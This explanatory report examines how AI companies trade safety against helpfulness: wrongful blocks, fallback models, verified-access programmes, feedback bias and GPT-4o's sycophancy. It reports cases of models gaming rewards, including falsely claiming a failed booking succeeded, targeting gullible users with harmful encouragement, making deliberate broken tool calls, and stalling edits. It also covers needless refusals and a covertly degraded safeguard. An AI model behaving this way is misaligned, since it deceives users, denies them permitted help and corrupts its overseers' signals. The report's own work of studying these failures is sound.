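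General information can still help someone choose a method or find a system's weaknesses. Even a broad overview of how poisonings go unnoticed may help a poisoner, whereas advice on getting treatment for a suspected overdose probably won't. But the figures don't prove that reframing made the answers safer, because models may have chosen general answers for the prompts that were hardest to answer safely.

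Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Across the different wordings of each ambiguous prompt, models gave only safe answers in 53 percent of cases, only unsafe ones in 21 percent, and a mixture in 25 percent. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, but it had also written the test prompts, which may have affected the result. When the researchers asked it how it should respond to prompts it had answered unsafely, it often said that it should limit its help or refuse.

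A language model graded all these answers. On ambiguous prompts, its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while one human rater's scores differed from the others' by 0.56. The large gap between general and reframed answers is therefore more convincing than the small differences between models.

The test covers only single prompts, so it can't show whether several safe answers could be dangerous together. A poisoner could ask about symptoms in one conversation, how the body breaks down a drug in another and hospital tests in a third. OpenAI's reward also scores each answer separately. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards use context from other conversations, which addresses part of this problem, but people can also combine answers from different companies' models.

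The reward can also make answers too vague. Suppose a full answer tells the nurse the toxic dose, and the safety grader gives it an uncertain score of 0.5. The helpfulness grader gives it 1.0, so the reward is 0.5. Advice to ring a poison centre gets 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. The model learns to leave out the dose. A test that looks only for refusals would miss the omission, and the nurse sees no refusal notice to complain about.

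Uppaal and colleagues found some evidence that this isn't happening on a large scale. When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task safely, its answer to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that comparison leaves out every task where either answer was unsafe, and the grader may overrate vague answers.

It is also unclear how well the other remedies would work on the largest models. Xue and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Chen and colleagues went up to 14 billion, and Kim and Kim tested no model above 80 billion. Kim and Kim also used only 256 safety examples and started from models without any instruction training, whereas a leading company combines far more varied data with reinforcement learning. Its model may already have learned to ignore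 the word "kill" in a programming question, which would leave less for these methods to fix. OpenAI suggests that safe-completion training works especially well on stronger models, but its best-controlled comparison used a smaller model similar to o4-mini. Its comparison of o3 and GPT-5 doesn't show how much of the difference came from better safety training and how much from a better model.

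## Making a wrongful block cost less

Better training won't remove every wrongful block, so companies also have to decide what a blocked user gets in place of an answer. For a nurse who asks about a painkiller overdose, there are five main possibilities:

| Response | What the nurse gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | No answer | No hint whether to reword, complain or look elsewhere |
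| Fallback | An immediate answer from a weaker model | The answer may be worse |
| Notice with a reason code | The subject of the rule that stopped the request | A poisoner can read it too |
| Appeal | A decision by a person | Too slow for an urgent question |
| Verified access | Fewer blocks from then on | Paperwork, waiting and possible rejection |

Companies can combine these approaches. Anthropic's apps, for example, switch to a weaker model and show a notice. A flat refusal has few advantages, because a poisoner still learns that the wording failed and the nurse doesn't learn why the request was blocked.

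Reason codes are mainly useful to software. An app can use the category that the API returns with a block to pick another model or to tell a nurse which rule blocked their question. It makes sense for the code to name only a broad subject, such as "biology", because a specific one like "toxic dose" would show a poisoner what to reword. The broad subject is still enough to help the nurse decide whether to complain.

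Notices can also point people to the wrong remedy. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain malicious code from a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. The tool refused and linked to Anthropic's usage policy and its Cyber Verification Program. Yet the policy Anthropic published that July counts taking malware apart to study it as benign. By that standard the classifier needed fixing, but the notice directed the defender to apply for verification.

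### When a weaker model takes over

Fallback is the quickest remedy and requires no action from the user, but developers who use the API have to set it up. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, they can write their own code to retry a flagged request on another model or have Anthropic's servers switch models for them. In some other Claude products, the switch is automatic and can't be turned off.

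How much this helps depends on the gap between the two models. The nurse may get an equally good answer from Opus. A programmer three hours into a job is worse off, because the weaker model takes over a half-finished plan it might not have chosen and may be unable to complete.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives some evidence from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. The safeguards triggered on about 35 percent of the tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone. When Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6 percent, a little above the 15.8 percent that Opus scored on the test by itself. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so the switch doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

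A switch is easy to miss in a long session. Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its logs, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Scientists who use Fable for data analysis have the same problem. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises them to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters. Even then, a colleague who runs the same prompts a month later may get a different mix of models, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

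### Scores for two models at once

Fallback also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with fallback on. Opus 4.8 retried every question that Fable's safeguards blocked, and the combined system got 93.18 percent right and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56 percent, which put Fable in 94th place.

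The gap of nearly 38 percentage points consists of questions that the safeguards stopped and Opus then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have stopped at least that share of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, presumably because few of the index's tasks involve biology or cybersecurity.

Customers can expect something like the higher GPQA score if their software falls back to Opus, and the lower one if it doesn't. Neither score measures how well Fable itself would do on all the questions. Evaluators couldn't measure this using Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

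Other testers made different choices. Artificial Analysis published a blended score, in which Opus answered about 8 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's own results on Fable 5.1 follow two rules. On a computer-use test, Anthropic gave the model zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On its other tests, it let Opus 4.8 finish cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finish biology tasks. Anyone comparing models therefore has to check the footnotes to see which rule applies to each score.

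Comparing the same model's scores under strict and loose safeguards is more informative. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 55.8 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The difference of about five points is a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards lower the model's score on that kind of work, though part of it could be chance.

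### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

All of these remedies depend on the user knowing that a safeguard was triggered. Users did not know when Fable 5's original safeguard against frontier-model development was triggered.

Anthropic described it in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, which said it covered requests such as building the systems that train these models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph the day after the launch and believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

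The card listed three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it. It could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it writes, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training only a small number of its parameters or a small add-on.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, around 30 percent of their requests would have got a weakened answer. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller.

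Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed that the company with the top model should not use it for frontier development, but that others should be free to.

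In WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect said developers wouldn't know whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic wouldn't tell them when the safeguard had triggered. He also said the policy could have undermined outside organisations that test models for safety, since a secretly weakened model would give them misleading results.

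On June 10, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity, and that the API would return a reason. A day later it revised the system card to match.

### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden because notices help people get around it. It told WIRED that it was worried, for example, about foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their own AI chips. Suppose a developer sends 20 versions of a forbidden request. If a notice appears on 14 of them, the developer can see which wordings work and build on the other six. To stop this, Anthropic has to block requests well beyond the ones it is worried about. Without notices, the developer gets 20 plausible answers, and working out which are subtly worse takes skill and time, so the safeguard can stay narrow.

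The revised system card removes the 0.03 percent estimate without replacing it, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmless requests the visible version catches. thezvi argues that visible interventions would have been less disruptive than hidden ones even at ten times the rate, or 0.3 percent, because hidden ones would lead far more people to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd.

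That argument is convincing, but there is also a simpler one for telling users when a safeguard intervenes. People who see that they have been moved to Opus can use another model or send a complaint. If Fable quietly gives them worse code, they may look for the mistake in their own work. Suppose a hidden intervention wastes five hours for a legitimate user and a visible switch wastes ten minutes. The visible safeguard could then catch 30 times as many legitimate requests without wasting more time in total. This comparison leaves out what adversaries can learn from the notices, which was Anthropic's main concern. But secrecy would also have cut off complaints, so Anthropic could have found wrongful interventions only through its own checks, and almost no one else could have tested its prediction of "very few false positives".

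Anthropic was right to reverse the policy, and it did so quickly. Some critics wanted more, including Willison, who would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. The change also applies only when a classifier flags a request, so users still get no notice when they run into the limits Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2.

### What verified access unlocks

Notices and fallback help after a block. Verified access can prevent the next one by loosening the safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for cybersecurity with several tiers:

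| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
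| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing with fewer refusals on stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three access tiers that replaced a single level in October 2026. All three include Mythos 5.2, so an approved independent researcher can use Anthropic's strongest model for defensive work. Individuals on OpenAI's programme get fewer refusals only on less capable models. Blue members still have the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and even Red members need separate approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

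OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, and its biology safeguards still apply to security teams. It also warns that its classifiers may block work that a tier allows.

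Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. In September 2026 it announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. They can use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only at that time, and Anthropic's September announcement doesn't list entry requirements. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Neither programme is much help to someone with a one-off question, such as a nurse asking about an overdose.

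### What applicants have to show

An individual who applies to Anthropic for Defense Access needs a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. They must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that the organisation replaces its API keys at least every seven days.

Red Team Access requires more, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A penetration-testing firm must provide one accepted proof of expertise, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it has at least two certified testers, and it can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for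 Specialized Access.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI verifies a government ID and runs know-your-customer checks like those at a bank. Individuals must also be adults with a paid plan, and since October they have needed a physical security key to keep their access.

Checking users' identity and purpose gives the company information that even a better classifier couldn't get from the prompt, because an authorised tester and a criminal may type exactly the same words. Suppose that 1 percent of strangers who ask for a working exploit intend to attack someone. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the company should refuse them all. If the checks reduce the share of attackers to one in 20,000, it should answer the same request.

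### Complaints about verification

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer in Estonia describes how Claude Code found a small security flaw in his own product, and how his work on the flaw then triggered its safeguards. He looked up the verification programme and objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up data protections with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. He pointed out that criminals use models without safeguards rather than apply for approval.

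Part of his complaint is more about the classifier than the programme. Anthropic says nobody needs verification to patch known issues, so the block was probably an ordinary false positive. Verification would have made him do paperwork because of Anthropic's mistake. If the company treats the programme as the answer to such complaints, it has less reason to fix the classifier.

Early in October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. Its target is now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. Even two days is too long for someone whose server is under attack, so security teams have to apply before they need access.

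Anthropic has also relaxed its rules on data retention. In April 2026, its *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep zero retention for internal work in the programme, but other members must still let Anthropic store their data. That is a demanding requirement for a security team, whose conversations may describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet.

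Small firms have a harder time qualifying for Red Team Access. A new testing company with one certified employee and no accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw would be ineligible, however good its work. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier. Security firms, whose whole business is usually client work, also need separate approval to use the access for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers write their own prompts.

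An organisation's location can also affect its access. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. Under its early October rules, Anthropic also considered an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. There are security reasons for such rules, but they also shut out honest defenders because of something those defenders can't change.

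Verification can also go wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports passing the identity check but still being turned down. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case, and the company's help page confirms that they can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed access from some Blue members because of a fault in its own process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Neither arrangement is much of an appeal. A reviewer who can look at the evidence and reverse the decision would help more than having people reapply.

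### Stolen and misused accounts

Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves. Suppose 10,000 verified accounts each send the same number of requests, and a thief uses one of them only for attacks. If a miss is again 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, that account cancels out the benefit of serving the other 9,999. If blocking a defender is ten times as harmful as this assumes, which is plausible for security work, it would take about ten such accounts to cancel out the benefit. Either way the margin is small, so the strict login rules are justified even though they annoy people.

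OpenAI's hardware keys protect against a thief who has only a password, because nobody can copy the login credential off the key. Anthropic has a seven-day limit on API keys, so a stolen one soon stops working. Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys from December 15, 2026.

These measures don't stop a dishonest employee who logs in normally. The risk is greatest where the most people have access. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including staff who were never individually checked. Red Team Access is limited to a named team whose organisation must confirm that it runs background checks.

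OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks won't prevent all misuse and says OpenAI also relies on its other safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often verified accounts are stolen or misused. Catching such an account means examining what it does after approval, which is why Anthropic requires members to let it store their data. If Anthropic dropped that requirement to satisfy its critics, it would need another way, such as the system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, to monitor the accounts with the loosest safeguards.

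## How user feedback misleads

Companies adjust refusals, fallbacks and access rules partly in response to what users tell them, and even honest users can mislead them. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 bans. This ratio of about 3 percent is an unreliable estimate of how often bans are mistaken, because many people with a good case never appeal and some people with a bad case do.

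### Who complains and who leaves

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 programmers asking about code and 1,000 nurses asking about overdoses in a month. One programmer in 50 reports it, but only one nurse in 500, so staff receive 20 reports about code and two about overdoses. If they go by the number of reports, they will think the coding problem is ten times as big. Complaints from large customers are also more likely to reach staff, because those customers can call a contact at the company and free users can't.

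Some blocked users leave without complaining. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 programmers, and each month 2 percent of those remaining complain and 30 percent give up on the product. The company receives 20 complaints in the first month, then 14, 10 and 7. Complaints have fallen by about two-thirds even though the classifier hasn't changed. If blocked accounts are also becoming less active, users may be leaving. Staff can check by dividing complaints by logged blocks for each subject, and by asking a random sample of blocked users, including some who left, what they were trying to do.

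No survey will reach the poisoner who got a useful answer.

Ratings come from an even smaller group. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, or "Love Reaction". The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they contain little information about nurses or programmers.

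The Indian news site ThePrint reports that Anthropic's study of sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, covered one million randomly chosen conversations and 100,000 rated conversations from user feedback. Comparing the two samples can show how much people who leave feedback differ from users in general. Anthropic said it used the study's findings to improve the training of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

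### What nobody learns from a blocked request

When a classifier blocks a question about toxins, nobody finds out what the user would have done with the answer. Computer scientists have studied this one-sided feedback since 1992 under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the original example, in which a learner in a packing plant decides which apples to taste based on their appearance. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. If the learner wrongly rejects a variety that looks odd, it never discovers the mistake. Spam filters and checks for card fraud have a similar problem.

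*Apple Tasting* (2023) models a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for an item in each round and sees the true label only if it predicted 1. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in the set it is choosing from. Learning succeeds if expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. For a safeguard, predicting 1 means answering, so it sees no label for the requests it blocks. If a classifier needlessly blocks 50 toxicology questions every day and gets no information about them, it will keep making 50 extra mistakes a day indefinitely.

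Safeguards are worse off than the apple taster, because even answering a request doesn't usually reveal the harm. A poisoner, for example, uses the answer somewhere else. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) also points out that the learner and its adversary have different histories to work from. An attacker knows what each of their blocked requests was for, while the company has to guess.

Statisticians call a closely related problem "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up in court or committed another crime. A program that predicts these outcomes can therefore learn only from the people earlier judges released.

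The problem can get worse each time a company retrains. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who publishes a model, scores each case, accepts those above a threshold and sees the outcome only for the accepted ones. The naive approach is to train the next model on accepted cases alone. If a company did this with a classifier that blocks nearly all virology, the only virology questions in the new training set would be the few that the old classifier had classified as safe, so retraining would probably change little.

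Anthropic avoids part of this problem by generating its training examples from written rules, since a language model can invent harmless virology questions that no user ever got an answer to. But staff still have to decide which questions count as harmless, and they can't do that from blocked traffic alone.

Reweighting the data may not help. This usual correction for a biased sample gives extra weight to the few observed cases that resemble the missing ones, so it can't correct for a kind of question the classifier has always blocked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions.

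### Reviewing a random sample

The classic remedy is to check some of the rejected items anyway. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this by adapting an older algorithm called STAP, which picks the items at random. The paper runs STAP separately for each type of decision, because some types are much more common than others, and checks more often where the imbalance is large. A company would similarly need separate samples for toxicology, virology and network security.

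A developer can't answer a random sample of requests for nerve agents to see what happens. But the model can write answers that only specialists see, and they can judge whether each answer would have helped an attacker and whether an honest user would have needed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' consistency to fill in missing outcomes. If toxicologists nearly always agree that a certain kind of blocked question is routine, staff can treat that judgement as the label. The method can't correct a mistake that all the toxicologists share, or distinguish a nurse from a poisoner who types the same words.

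Staff also need to review allowed requests, or they will find only wrongful blocks. A random sample of all allowed requests is nearly useless for this. If a service allows almost 10 million requests a day and five of them are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.5 percent chance of including even one. Suppose three of the five are among the 20,000 allowed requests that scored closest to the threshold, and staff review a random tenth of those. They then have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one in a day and an 89 percent chance over a week. They should still check a few requests that scored further below the threshold, because a good jailbreak gets a low score.

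If complaints suggest something very different from what a review of sampled conversations finds, the complaints are unrepresentative. But when customers store their own conversations, the developer can't draw the sample and would have to ask the customers' security teams to do it.

### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

Selection can mislead a company about which errors matter. Ratings can also change the model itself, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

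OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores each response with several reward signals, which cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

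Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, so managers had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and they chose to release the model.

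The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones, and that users, AI experts and former executives were increasingly alarmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

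Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is plausible, but the company published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

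OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

User feedback both contributed to this failure and helped expose it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether someone liked one answer. The people who complained that weekend were describing a pattern they could see after comparing answers or considering the conversation as a whole. When ratings improve but experienced testers grow uneasy, a company should find out what bothers the testers before it launches.

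### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment gives a cleaner test of what such a signal does. Han and colleagues trained a small model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a third reward for a Llama model, beside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave three versions to real users and varied only the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
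|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned that people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so it started ending chats. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The paper's introduction says the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness scores contradict this.

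The gain is also smaller than it sounds. Hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, so the company changed the model's manner towards everyone to get about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

The most important finding for safeguards is that the predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the model refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A developer who adds ratings to training should therefore check correct refusals separately, since average satisfaction may improve only because the model has stopped making them.

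### Harm that earns good ratings

Users can be pleased with responses that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. The most common severe problem, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

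In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some people later wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, but a rating records only how the user felt about the answer at the time. People who had acted on false beliefs mostly still held them, so they had no reason to complain. The study can't show that people liked the harmful part, since a warm or detailed answer may also please them. Sharma and colleagues also warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may contain more problems.

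In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what happens when a developer trains on user ratings for many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the responses, and the researchers repeatedly retrained Llama on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

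In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When only 2 percent of these users were gullible enough to reward encouragement, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

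Averages hide this behaviour. If 2 percent of users are gullible and the model gives harmful advice to all of them but nobody else, 98 percent of users still get good answers. When 2 percent of users were gullible, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

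The study involved no real users, and the researchers concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. They also tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters. The study therefore shows that this can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does in commercial training. Developers can still use the findings to design better checks, by comparing answers for different kinds of users and reading flagged conversations from the training data.

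One well-documented case with real users comes from the company behind the code editor Cursor, which trains its Composer model on how programmers react to its work and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways this training went wrong. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file, and the team had been discarding examples with broken calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, since those examples never earned a bad score. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

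User ratings could also mislead a company about refusals. If the company leaves refused requests out of its ratings data, a model can avoid a bad score on a hard question by refusing it. If the company includes them, users will mark down correct refusals along with needless ones. Someone has to separate the correct refusals from the needless ones before the company trains on the ratings.

### What people say in their next message

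Users also give feedback in their messages, such as when they reply "that's wrong" or rephrase a question. This feedback contains more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but researchers disagree about how useful it is.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that praise was a poor sign of a good answer. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read examples, they found users thanking the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak and praised the model to coax it further. A company that trained on praise could therefore reinforce compliance with improper requests.

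Users in these conversations seldom complained about refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of responses in LMSYS and under 1 percent in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. A drop in overall dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence about over-refusal. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

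Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had criticised. In one comparison on LMSYS, an automated judge preferred answers written using the user's criticism over answers written from scratch only 19 percent of the time. This rose to 48 percent when the judge could also read the criticism. Training on rewritten answers helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, harder tasks.

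Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the judges are the problem. They took answers from the model o3, had another model plant an error in each, and asked two models to improve the result with and without a user's comment. With the comment, the share of errors repaired rose from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for the larger model and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the smaller one. On real conversations, the figures rose from 70 to 89 percent and from 26 to 53 percent, respectively.

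When only the version with the comment had fixed the fault, an automated judge picked that version in 34 percent of real conversations for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. Judges seem to struggle with the same faults that models can't find unaided. A company that relies on such a judge could throw away a correct repair because another answer reads better.

The planted errors provide stronger evidence than the real conversations because the researchers knew what was wrong. In the real conversations, they counted a fault as fixed when the new answer addressed the user's comment, which favours the model that had read the comment. Their automated check also agreed only weakly with human readers on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

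Even correct feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. When the researchers used a model to classify real comments, it marked 47.9 percent as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error in the recipe. Likewise, a toxicologist who wants fuller answers may have a good case for verified access without having found an error in the rules for the public.

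The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The content of a complaint can help staff fix a particular fault, but praise and blame make a poor training signal. Staff will learn more from reading "you left out the dose" in the nurse's message than from many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### Feedback from people with bad intentions

Attackers can also submit false feedback on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. Some may want a model to treat harmful answers as good, or a filter to ignore something dangerous. Others may try to make a filter block legitimate users, for instance to hurt a competitor or silence a group. Williams and colleagues mention malicious steering as one reason for bad ratings, and think users might even train a model to produce harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profile.

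Dishonest ratings are more worrying when users rate few messages. If users rate one message in 1,000, a million messages produce 1,000 ratings, and 100 dishonest ones would make up a tenth of the total.

Warning signs of poisoned feedback include a sudden run of similar reports, many reports from new or linked accounts, and a change in ratings on one subject when the model hasn't changed. The basic defence is to use feedback to suggest changes but never to make them automatically. Staff should reproduce a reported fault before acting on it, limit how much any account or organisation can influence the data, test a stricter filter on the legitimate work it might interrupt, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have published how often people try to poison feedback about their AI safeguards.

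These precautions also slow the handling of honest reports. The delay is justified for changes to a classifier that guards against weapons, but probably not for fixing a fault that blocks the word "hello".

### Eleven months without a filter

Companies also pay people to chat with models and rate the answers, and the systems these people use need safeguards too. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biology classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

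The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively basic attackers. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

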